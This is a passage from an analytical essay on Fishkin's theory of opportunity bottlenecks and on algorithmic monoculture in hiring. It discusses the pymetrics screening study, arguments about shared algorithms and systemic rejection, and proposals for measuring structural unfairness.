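| Résumé screener shared by many employers | Strict if nobody reads the applications it rejects, and pervasive within its sector | Depends on how well it predicts performance, and on what employers count as performance |

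The medical licence counts as a mild bottleneck because most careers do not require it. Severity depends on the share of a society's opportunities that a requirement controls, so the licence is mild even for someone who has wanted to be a doctor since childhood.

A society can help people through a bottleneck or create ways around it. If most jobs require English, for example, the government can fund lessons, and employers can drop the requirement where it matters little. "Ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on the first application form, make a bottleneck less strict. Under most versions, employers can still reject an applicant for a conviction, but only after considering the application. Fishkin explains that discarding every applicant with a conviction is an easy way to shorten a pile of applications, so employers lose some people they would have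 hired after a closer look.

This also helps answer critics who say that the market will solve the problem because competitors can profit by hiring good workers whom others irrationally reject. Fishkin replies that people made the same argument against all discrimination law, which is true but does not refute the argument. A better answer is that competitors would also have to pay for the extra interviews needed to find the good workers among the rejected applicants.

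Whether an employer's rule narrows opportunity overall depends on what other employers do. A minimum height requirement at a few firms is a mild bottleneck, but it adds to a severe one if many other firms disadvantage women in other ways. A practice that excludes most applicants can also widen opportunity overall, if it helps people whom other employers turn away. In a 1993 case, a small Korean-owned cleaning company in Chicago recruited by word of mouth and hired almost only Korean immigrants. The appeals court ruled for the company, and Judge Richard Posner remarked that such businesses give immigrants a first step up in a labour market that often discriminates against them. Fishkin finds the claim plausible but debatable, and points out that the court had no evidence about it. The company's hiring records could not have settled the question, because the answer depends on how other employers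 treat immigrants.

### Opportunity pluralism

Fishkin's broader ideal, opportunity pluralism, has four principles:

1. People in a society should hold a variety of values and goals.
2. As many valued goods and roles as possible should not depend on outranking other people.
3. Many paths should lead to these goods and roles, with as few bottlenecks as possible.
4. Many different institutions should have the authority to shape opportunities.

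He offers this as an alternative to making opportunities equal, which he considers impossible. Families will always differ, and nobody can separate a person's merit from the advantages that helped develop it. There is also no fair starting point for competition, because each success brings further opportunities.

Several critics doubt that Fishkin needs to give up the older ideal of equal opportunity. Yuval Levin objects in Brookings' *In Praise of Unachievable Goals* (2014) that people can work towards an ideal they will never fully achieve. Fishkin largely concedes the point in Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, where he also describes loosening bottlenecks as a direction to work in. In a review titled *Joseph Fishkin*, Albertsen (2015) adds that a theory of equal opportunity could require everyone to have several options that they value. The warrior society example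 shows that an equal chance at one prize is not enough, but equality could still be the right goal when there are many prizes.

### Pluralism among algorithms

Jain and colleagues apply Fishkin's theory to algorithms. They treat patterned inequality and algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on similar models, as problems of severity, and compounding injustice as a problem of legitimacy. They distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. An algorithm has mathematical legitimacy if it is accurate at the task its designers set. It has social legitimacy if there is a good reason for setting that task and letting the answer control the opportunity. An algorithm that perfectly predicted success in battle would have mathematical legitimacy, but the warrior society would still need to justify giving all its good things to the best fighters.

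One of their examples is a résumé screener that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment. A single firm may see no problem with this. But if every firm does the same, people who stopped work to care for a child or recover from an illness may be unable to find a job again. Each screener could have this effect even if it treats racial groups alike, and auditors may miss it because they don't usually compare applicants with employment gaps to those without.

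The researchers define algorithmic pluralism as a situation in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity. They then ask what has to be plural, and distinguish five possibilities:

1. the components of the algorithms, such as the type of model or what it is trained to achieve
2. the features and criteria used to judge people
3. the decision-making processes around the algorithms
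4. the decision-makers
5. the opportunities themselves, so that people with many different skills, identities and life paths have a variety of chances to gain things they value

Among human institutions, these kinds of pluralism usually go together. An army, an orchestra and a hedge fund make their own decisions and look for different talents, so different people succeed at each. When institutions use algorithms, some kinds of pluralism can exist without others. A hundred employers that buy the same screening tool are still separate decision-makers, but they may all reject the same people. Conversely, a hundred employers could build different models that all favour the same small group. Jain and colleagues conclude that only the fifth kind of pluralism is necessary, and that the others are valuable only to the extent that they help achieve it.

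They support this with an imaginary society in which everyone's access to opportunity depends on one algorithm that applies one criterion. The society is so rich that the top 99% receive a good standard of living and a choice of meaningful work. The algorithm changes every year, so a different 1% miss out each time. The society has none of the first four kinds of pluralism, yet nearly everyone has good opportunities nearly all the time.

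The yearly change matters because an algorithm that never changed could exclude the same 1% of people for a whole forty-year career, like the bank that refused the same 100 people every year. If the algorithm instead excluded a random 1% each year, about a third of people would be excluded at least once in that time, and about 6% would be excluded more than once.

This example also shows a gap in the definition of severity. The algorithm is as pervasive as the warrior contest, because every opportunity depends on it, and as strict, because nobody it rejects can get in another way. It is tolerable because almost everyone passes and those who fail can soon try again. In his article, Fishkin says we should consider how many people a bottleneck affects, but he treats this as separate from severity. Jain and colleagues include the range of people affected in pervasiveness, but everyone in both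 societies has to face the algorithm. A useful measure would also need to count how many people a bottleneck stops, and for how long.

Fishkin would probably still object to the 99% society. He told The Inequality Podcast (2025) that a government that set up every competition would have too much control, even if it offered people many opportunities. Whoever runs the algorithm could decide next year to reward only 50%, or only their own supporters. Jain and colleagues can reply, consistently with their view, that having several decision-makers is then valuable because it protects the fifth kind of pluralism. But someone who thinks it wrong for everybody to depend on one authority's goodwill would object even if that authority never abused its position, because they value having several decision-makers for its own sake.

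### Whether severity comes first

Jain and colleagues argue that severity is a more urgent concern than legitimacy. They accept that people may demand an end to an illegitimate algorithm whatever its reach, but they argue that severity is also a sufficient reason to intervene, however legitimate the algorithm is. They quote Fishkin's remark that the importance of loosening a bottleneck depends "in significant part" on its severity.

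That remark is more cautious than their conclusion. In his article, Fishkin writes that the case for intervening is strongest when a bottleneck is both severe and arbitrary, and that other considerations can outweigh that case.

It makes sense for a regulator to look first at the most severe requirements, because an arbitrary test does more harm when most of a city's employers use it than when only one does. A severe requirement can also call for public action when no employer has done anything wrong, as when a government pays for English lessons. But the right action depends largely on whether the requirement is legitimate. If it is arbitrary, employers should drop it, but if it is legitimate, it may be better to help more people meet it.

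The priority is less convincing as a ranking of how strong people's complaints are. Suppose one small firm in a large city refuses to hire Black applicants, while most firms require English. The language requirement closes off far more jobs, but a Black applicant whom the small firm turns away has a stronger complaint against it than a non-English speaker has against an employer who needs English speakers. Fishkin accepts that discrimination law has purposes other than reducing bottlenecks. He thinks the law ignores discrimination against red-haired people because it is too rare to limit anyone's opportunities much, but bans even isolated religious discrimination to protect religious freedom. Yet a woman whom one employer rejects for her red hair can reasonably say that the employer treated her unfairly, even though she can find another job.

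Critics have also found legitimacy hard to define. Albertsen questions how useful it is to call a bottleneck legitimate to the extent that it serves goals "we deem to be legitimate". The review of *Bottlenecks* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that judging a college's admissions criteria by its mission only raises the question of whether the mission is legitimate. In Brookings' *Statism and Status*, the political theorist William Galston asks who should decide, and argues that if an employer believes every job in the firm requires English, the government should have to show that this is unreasonable.

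Jain and colleagues have a partial answer, since regulators can see how severe a bottleneck is from the pattern of outcomes without agreeing on what makes a decision legitimate. But regulators still have to decide which outcomes count as valuable opportunities. Fishkin makes that judgment using a deliberately minimal idea of a flourishing life, which rules out lives of suffering or very narrow limits but doesn't rank the rest.

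### More routes to the same number of places

Adding routes does not by itself add good positions. Suppose 1,000 young people in the warrior society compete each year for 100 places. If the society fills half the places by a test of strategy instead of strength, some clever but weak people will become warriors, but 900 people will still miss out. A second contest at twenty-five would help late developers, but every place reserved for it leaves one fewer for sixteen-year-olds.

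Changing who gets scarce places can still be worthwhile. Fishkin describes how the University of Texas's main campus once took most of its undergraduates from 10% of the state's high schools. After a court struck down its affirmative action programme, the state required the university to admit top graduates from every high school on grades alone. Students admitted this way had considerably lower test scores than the others, but in most years they earned better first-year grades. The policy opened a route for rural and poor students of every race, though some applicants who would have got in under the old rules presumably lost out.

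Spreading rejections among more people may also have cumulative effects. OnLabor's *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III* notes that two hiring patterns that start with the same total employment might later differ, because of how people fare as they encounter one employer after another, but it treats this as an open empirical question.

Fishkin's fuller reply is that the number of places is not fixed either. On the podcast, he says that more openings at colleges that offer an impressive education would directly loosen the constraint. Williams's essay helps to show the limits of this approach. Some goods, such as university education, are scarce only because supply is short or few people currently qualify, and a government can build more universities. Others, such as positions of command, are scarce by nature, because nobody can command unless others do not.

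For goods that are scarce by nature, Fishkin's second principle implies separating them from other goods. The warriors receive the best food, housing and pay along with their rank. If everyone had decent food and housing, 900 people would still fail to become warriors each year, but they would lose much less by failing. Albertsen complains that Fishkin never discusses the stakes of competition, meaning the rewards attached to each position. Separating goods seems to reduce those stakes, though a society would have to do it mainly through wages, taxes and public services.

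### Routes of unequal worth

People with many routes open to them can also end up in very different positions. Fishkin wants opportunities to look less like a pyramid and more like a city, with roads running in every direction. Galston thinks this is unattainable because every society ranks occupations, and the places near the top are scarce by definition. He expects that people who lose the competition for those places will rightly see the alternatives as "consolation prizes".

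A country can offer several respected careers and still decide early who may enter some of them, as Germany does. Fishkin admires German vocational training, which has more prestige than similar training in the United States. But his book also discusses the Gymnasium, the academic secondary school, as a bottleneck, because it sorts children at a relatively young age into those who will be able to attend university and those who will not.

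The fifth kind of pluralism is meant to prevent this by requiring that people have chances at things they value. But what people value depends partly on what they have seen. The podcast's host, the economist Steven Durlauf, recalls a doctor who grew up on a reservation and excelled in biochemistry at college. When a professor suggested medical school, the student replied that he hadn't known Indians could be doctors. If he had become a laboratory technician and been content, a survey would have recorded that he had an opportunity he valued.

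Routes are also hard to compare in principle. *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) argues that the two ideals conflict. In the warrior society, everyone wants the same prize, so it is easy to see whose chances are better. When people pursue different goals by different paths, there may be no common scale for comparing those paths. Pluralism can therefore make a hierarchy harder to detect. Incomes and health still provide some evidence, as does whether well-off parents encourage their own children to take a given route.

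Fishkin relies on more than variety. Corak (2014), in *Joseph Fishkin’s book, “Bottlenecks,” explains why inequality lowers social mobility*, quotes his view that anyone who cares about equal opportunity should also want to limit inequality of income and wealth. If electricians and lawyers had similar incomes, fewer people would see one career as a consolation for missing the other. Some difference in prestige would probably remain, so Galston is right that some hierarchy will always remain. Galston agrees that pluralism can do good in the middle of the hierarchy, where some jobs have needlessly restrictive requirements and misguided ideas steer young people away from work they would enjoy.

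### Strict requirements with good reasons

Some bottlenecks should stay strict. Fishkin says he would want his surgeon to be as skilled as possible, and that medical schools are right to select for this. The Notre Dame review adds that admission standards encourage students to work hard, and that clear criteria can limit the influence of connections and prejudice.

This last benefit is a serious problem for anyone who wants more routes. Someone with no contacts can pass a published exam. If an employer replaces the exam with referrals, internships and informal interviews, it adds routes, but the same well-connected people may be best placed to use all of them. Jain and colleagues can reply that the change fails their test because it increases only the first four kinds of pluralism.

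Fishkin would keep strict standards where skill matters but loosen the requirements that come before them. Medical schools could admit more students, including people who decide on medicine at thirty, and could check which admissions criteria mainly reward having highly educated parents. The final licensing exam could stay just as hard. People who fail an exam like this can often find out what went wrong and retake it, but applicants rejected by a résumé screener often do not learn why. If other employers use the same screener, applying elsewhere may not give them a second chance.

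## When many employers use the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where growers who all plant one crop can lose everything to a single disease. Monoculture is common in hiring, partly because few employers can afford to build their own software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* treats it as a severe bottleneck and reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same screening service.

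Critics mainly fear that monoculture will lead to systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Systemic rejection can be fair, as when every law firm turns down a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. Critics are worried about people whom a shared algorithm misjudges.

### An arbitrary rule at one firm and at every firm

The best-known argument against monoculture comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and from Deborah Hellman, who also developed the idea of compounding injustice. In 2022 they asked what is wrong with a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it does not help the employer find good workers. But they doubt that an employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. An employer with a silly rule mainly hurts itself, and the people it rejects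 can apply to employers with other rules.

Their argument can be set out in three premises:

1. An employer does not wrong an applicant merely by using an arbitrary rule.
2. Shutting someone out of a large share of the available jobs or loans does serious harm, and serious harm needs a justification.
3. When many employers use the same arbitrary rule, it shuts the same people out of a large share of jobs, and nothing justifies it.

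Creel and Hellman conclude that the moral problem is the scale of the exclusion. They add that even a useful rule may not be sufficiently justified at that scale, because its only merit may be serving the employers.

Anyone who thinks an employer treats a woman unfairly by rejecting her for her red hair will deny the first premise. But the other two premises support the conclusion without it, since a rule that wrongs people a little at one firm can do far more harm when a hundred firms use it.

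Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants because of some quirk in their screening. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion if the quirks are unrelated, but one in ten if the employers share the same quirk. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases. That rate could also be equal for men and women and for every racial group, so the screening could satisfy the usual fairness criteria while every employer rejected the same qualified people.

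Algorithms can learn accidental patterns from their training data. If the few graduates of a certain college happened to perform badly at work, a model may mark down everyone who went there. Several vendors that train their models on the same data may all learn the same accidental pattern, so Creel and Hellman doubt that breaking up a dominant vendor would be enough. They suggest choosing at random among models that perform about equally well. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model picks nine of the ten but misses Juan, while another misses Alice instead. Each model makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either.

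| Interviews from ten employers | All use the model that misses Juan | Each draws one of the two models at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight applicants both models pick | 10 | 10 |
| Alice | 10 | 5 on average |
| Juan | 0 | 5 on average |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

The employers hold the same number of interviews either way. With random draws, the chance that Juan gets no interview is less than one in a thousand.

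### Early measurements

Algorithms that make unrelated mistakes will sometimes all fail the same person by coincidence, so a count of people whom every algorithm fails does not by itself reveal a monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divided the observed rate of shared failure by the rate that unrelated mistakes would produce. If two models each fail 10% of people and their mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of people should be failed by both. If the observed rate is 5%, the ratio is 5.

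The researchers trained groups of models on data about German borrowers and US census respondents. In some groups, every model learned from the same records, while in others each model learned from different records drawn from the same source. Models that shared records usually failed the same individuals more often than models that didn't, although their error rates were almost identical. The census data showed little of this effect when the researchers compared racial groups, because the models failed the same people more than they failed the same groups.

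Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had less consistent effects. In one experiment with photographs, models built from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from the same foundation model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. In all eleven datasets, competing systems failed on the same cases more often than chance would explain. On one set of speech recordings, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improving one system did little for these cases.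 Cases that all of a system's competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but on average only 10% of the mistakes it did correct.

Some of this overlap may come from hard cases rather than shared components, since a muffled recording is hard for any system. Toups and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, reasoning that a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another. They also found that dermatologists diagnosing skin conditions from photographs agreed in their successes and failures even more than the models did. But the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the dermatologists' agreement did not vary in this way. None of these experiments involved real applicants.

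### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics assessed applicants using 12 or 16 online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, which was about 58% of applicants for an average position.

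Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone whom pymetrics did not recommend. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count the lack of a recommendation as a rejection. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so someone who played badly had the same results sent to every other pymetrics client they applied to during that time.

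The researchers first compared racial groups with all positions combined. Pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. The company had published similar results from its own analysis.

The results changed when the researchers examined each position separately, in line with US guidelines on employee selection. They applied the four-fifths rule together with a test of statistical significance, and corrected for the significant differences that would appear by chance when testing hundreds of positions.

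| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Further applications pymetrics would have recommended at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row is a better guide to the size of the harm than the 25.87%. For Black applicants, the missing recommendations amount to about 7% of all their applications. The 25.87% includes applications that pymetrics recommended and others that it would have turned down under any rule, so it is not the share of people whom the algorithm wrongly rejected.

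These gaps appeared even though the games do not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that the result surprised her because the company's earlier audits had found no measurable bias. The study does not establish what caused the gaps. One possibility is that the applicants differed from the people whose results pymetrics had used to test the model.

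### How a wider view hid the disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the contrast with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each kind of job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of Black to white rate |
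|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The two gaps cancel out in the total, but a Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the tool's preference for Black warehouse workers. Pooling can also hide a gap by diluting it. If one position in four has a ratio of 0.7 and the others treat the groups equally, the overall ratio may be above 0.9.

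A wider assessment does not always reveal more injustice. The pooled analysis covered 156 employers but missed disparities that a separate test of each position found. However, the earlier arguments for looking at whole pathways were for following the same people from one decision to the next, whereas pooling adds up the decisions and discards the information about who applied for which position. An auditor needs that information to compare groups position by position and to find people whom every employer rejects.

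Examining positions separately also has a drawback, because small groups provide little statistical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not stated theirs. They therefore think the true number of affected applications is higher. The proportions could be higher or lower, depending on who chose not to answer.

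The summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also says that such tools increase racial bias. The data cannot show this, because nobody recorded how the same employers would have judged these applicants without pymetrics. The study's nearest comparison is an experiment in which Patrick Kline and other economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That figure measures something different, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified.

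### Rejected everywhere

Most people in the data applied to only one pymetrics position, but more than half a million applied to several. Of those who applied to four, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of the positions. Of the only 522 people who applied to exactly ten, it recommended 4%, or about 21 people, for none.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with a baseline that treats each decision as independent, so that the chance of being rejected everywhere is the product of the individual rejection rates. For an average position, pymetrics did not recommend about 42% of applicants. If its decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four such positions would not be recommended for any of them (0.42⁴), compared with 10% in the data. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications.

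Sometimes the cause was a shared model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model within 330 days got the same score both times. But this happened to few applicants. More often, an applicant was assessed by different pymetrics models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

The excess over the baseline doesn't by itself prove that the shared vendor was responsible. Suppose four employers decide separately, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting any applicant in the stronger half of the pool and a 64% chance of rejecting any applicant in the weaker half. The average rejection rate is again 42%, but about 8% of applicants would get rejections from all four. So ordinary differences between candidates could produce much of the pattern without any shared algorithm.

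Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out using data from Kline's experiment, where no single vendor screened the applications. In that data, the baseline predicted the rate of systemic rejection very well. But the economists had deliberately made their fictitious résumés about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability and experience. Independent decisions about equally good candidates should match the baseline, so the comparison is weaker evidence against monoculture than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were and that this affects their conclusion about systemic rejection. This limitation doesn't affect the finding of adverse impact.

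They also ran a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants' stored game results through 495 of its models, which yielded usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%. By pymetrics's own standards, then, the people it had rejected everywhere they applied were suitable for some jobs.

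Nobody applies for 495 jobs, and a recommendation for a warehouse job in another country doesn't help an accountant in London. For each applicant, the researchers therefore found the people assessed by at least one of the same models, assumed they were looking for similar work, and considered only the models that had assessed those people. When they drew models at random from this set, an applicant had to be assessed by 25 of them for the chance of rejection by all to fall below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The number needed for a job offer would be higher still, because a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

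Creel, who also worked on this study, said that when one vendor dominates, "their quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector" (Fortune, 2026). The data are consistent with that concern, but they come from one company that uses an unusual method, scoring games. Models that read résumés might agree with each other more or less often.

### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture need not leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will not get one, however many algorithms the employers use. Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

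If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. The top two candidates get the jobs, so C gets no job in the two rankings that put C last, which is a 2 in 6 chance.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 (6 × 6) pairs of rankings. Firm 1 passes over C in the four rankings that put A or B first. Firm 2 then chooses between C and the other remaining candidate, and it prefers the other in three of its six rankings. C therefore gets no job in 12 (4 × 3) of the 36 pairs, a chance of one third, which is the same as when the firms share an algorithm.

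The example also shows that an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next, even when both use the same ranking. The runner-up at Firm 1 becomes the favourite at Firm 2 because the top-ranked applicant is no longer available.

Examples that seem to show the opposite often rely on an unstated increase in the number of jobs. In one from Toups and colleagues, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two are jobless, and if they reject different people, nobody is. But the second outcome requires jobs for all ten candidates, while in the first the companies fill only eight. The example of ten employers with a 10% error rate also depends on every employer accepting everyone who passes, though most employers have a limited number of openings.

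One of several defences of the objection that Hedden and Raghavan consider is that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole racial group, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than all ninety are. They reply that ninety different algorithms can leave a group jobless without any of them ranking its members last. A candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Whether a shared algorithm is riskier for a group depends on what kinds of bias the available algorithms have. Separate algorithms are safer if every available one has an extreme bias against some group, and a single algorithm is safer if none does.

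They also reject the argument that a variety of algorithms is better because it may give most people some chance of a job, while a fixed ranking gives each candidate either a certain job or none. If, on merit, one candidate should have a 90% chance of a job and another 10%, giving the job to the first for certain comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

A third worry is that monoculture leaves the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms can also keep leaving out the same people. If two firms each hire their top candidate, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B isn't hired. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still isn't hired.

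The pymetrics data weaken this reply for at least one real system. The company did not let anyone replay its games within 330 days, so its clients could not take account of any improvement in someone's results during that time. Pymetrics chose this interval and could shorten it without giving up its shared models.

### Who goes without

Monoculture can change which people lack jobs even if it doesn't change how many do. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which all firms want the same candidates but can only estimate how good each one is. If the firms share an algorithm, one low estimate puts a good candidate below every firm's cutoff. When firms make separate estimates, she needs only one of them to recognize her quality, and as the number of firms grows, the jobs go almost entirely to the best candidates, provided that very large errors are rare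 enough.

Their result supports part of Creel and Hellman's complaint. A monoculture leaves out more people whom firms would have wanted had they known them better, and weaker candidates take their places. But successful applicants do better in one respect, because everyone who gets an offer from one firm gets an offer from all of them and can take her first choice.

When employers use separate algorithms, people who can send more applications also have an advantage, since each application is a new chance. In US college admissions, students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. A shared algorithm reduces that advantage. Peng and Garg add that their model does not address how a monoculture might spread racial or other biases.

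Hedden and Raghavan accept this objection about information. They also cite a 2021 model by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg in which two firms can adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own methods. Each firm does better by adopting it, but together they hire weaker candidates than if both had kept their own methods. Neither firm considers the information its separate judgement would have added to the market.

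Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration most compelling. Suppose recruiters see candidates in the order a platform ranks them, and the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone good. The platform counts each pass as a sign of low quality and stops showing her, so nobody discovers the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan model the problem as a repeated choice between two options of unknown quality, in which everyone picks whichever has done better so far. They prove that, over a long enough period, at least one of several groups that don't share their experience is more likely to identify the better option than a single group that shares everything. This is because an unlucky start is less likely to mislead every separate group than to mislead a single one.

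Firms cannot all employ the same top-ranked candidate, so some have to try people further down the list, which limits this problem in hiring. In simulations with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate judgements still produced better results than an ordinary shared algorithm.

They answer both objections by combining the algorithms. An ensemble averages the scores that the separate algorithms would have given each candidate, producing one ranking for all firms. In their simulations of a single round of hiring, the ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. Over repeated rounds, firms that pooled all their initial information also hired better people than firms that kept it to themselves.

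Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical. A vendor combining the judgements of a thousand hiring managers would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the work. They expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good people the shared algorithm misses. But the theoretical guarantee they cite is modest. When firms choose their own methods, the total value of their hires could in the worst case fall to half of what is possible, although the loss is usually much smaller.

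An ensemble also differs from the random draw that Creel and Hellman recommend, which leaves the number of mistakes about the same but spreads them over more people. Averaging reduces the number of mistakes, but every employer still makes the ones that remain. If averaging the two models in the earlier example still left Juan just below the cutoff, he would again get no interviews from the ten employers.

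### Interviews and jobs

The two sides largely measure different things. Bommasani and colleagues observed which applicants pymetrics recommended but do not know whom the employers hired. Hedden and Raghavan ask who ends up with a job and assume, for simplicity, that algorithms make the whole decision. Both could be right, because pymetrics may have kept some people from being considered by any human while the number of people with jobs stayed the same.

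The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to interviews. One person can hold only one full-time job, so when the favourite accepts an offer, other employers turn to someone else. But the favourite can attend ten interviews, and in the example above a shared model gives eight or nine people all the interviews while Juan gets none. In this respect, screening for interviews is more like giving film awards than hiring. Hedden and Raghavan recognise film awards as an exception, because every jury can honour the same actor and a shared ranking therefore excludes more people.

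They would answer that an interview is worth little to someone who does not get the job. They compare an applicant whom the software screens out to a team that misses the playoffs but had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but think a system that grants more interviews is not much better unless it also changes who is hired.

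It might well change that. A recruiter who meets Juan can learn things his score left out, and if ten recruiters never meet him, none of them can correct the mistake. This is the objection about information that Hedden and Raghavan accept, applied to an earlier stage. How much it matters depends on how well recruiters judge the people they meet, and recruiters have their own biases, some of them shared.

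The assumption of a fixed number of jobs is also only approximately true. If every firm pursues the same few candidates, most offers will fail and some positions may stay empty for months. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a caveat and call for studies of markets that move towards or away from a shared algorithm. A researcher would need to link the vendor's recommendations to employment records for the same people. The linked records would show whether applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend for any job soon found work with employers that used other methods, or were still looking a year later.

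## Measuring and regulating unfairness beyond one decision

Linking a vendor's recommendations to employment records would answer one question about one company, but auditors and regulators need measures they can use routinely, with data that somebody already holds or could be required to keep. Recent proposals differ mainly in what auditors would measure: people's surroundings, a system's departures from a stated ideal, or what happens to people after an institution adopts a model.

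### Measuring people's surroundings

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that auditors should look at where and how people live as well as who they are. Co-author Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that fairness metrics cannot detect some injustices.

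A sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, belongs to a person, while a social determinant is a feature of a place, institution or policy that directly influences people's attributes, such as the quality of local schools or the distance to a hospital. Two Black women may live in very different conditions, while a Black family and a white family on the same street breathe the same polluted air. Comparing people only by race and sex misses both facts. Fairness researchers have rarely been able to check for the effects of local conditions because their standard datasets leave out addresses.

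Their main example is a model of college admissions with a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region. Applicants' academic preparation depends on their region, and within a region it does not depend on race. The college then reserves places for minority applicants. These invented figures fit the model:

| | Applicants | Admitted with one cutoff for all | Admitted with 90 places reserved for the minority |
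|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 300 | 30 | 48 |
| Minority, rich region | 100 | 30 | 42 |
| Majority, poor region | 300 | 30 | 18 |
| Majority, rich region | 300 | 90 | 72 |

Majority applicants from the poor region went to the same schools as their minority neighbours, but they lose 40% of their places, compared with 20% for majority applicants from the rich region. Of the 30 extra places for the minority, 12 go to applicants from the rich region.

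Tang and colleagues also prove a result they call a paradox. The college must require a higher score from a majority applicant in the poor region than from a minority applicant in the rich one, unless the regions are unequal enough compared with the gap the quota creates between the two groups' admission rates. The harm therefore becomes harder to avoid as the regions become more equal.

This result depends on how the college sets its cutoffs. In the table, each group has one cutoff for both regions, and the majority's is higher. That would be true under any quota at or above the minority's share of applicants, however unequal the regions were. The condition matters if the college also takes the same share of each group from each region, here the top 22.5% of minority applicants and the top 15% of majority applicants. With regions this unequal, the top 15% in the poor region includes people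 with much lower scores than the top 22.5% in the rich one. If the regions became nearly equal, majority applicants from the poor region would need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. That is not very surprising, because the disadvantage the racial quota was meant to offset would have nearly disappeared.

Tang and colleagues assume that race makes no difference within a region, so their model automatically favours targeting regions. They acknowledge that they leave out discrimination inside schools. US courts have barred racial quotas in admissions since 1978, so the example is more a warning about remedies that consider only race than a description of current practice.

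### Evidence from incomes and breast screening

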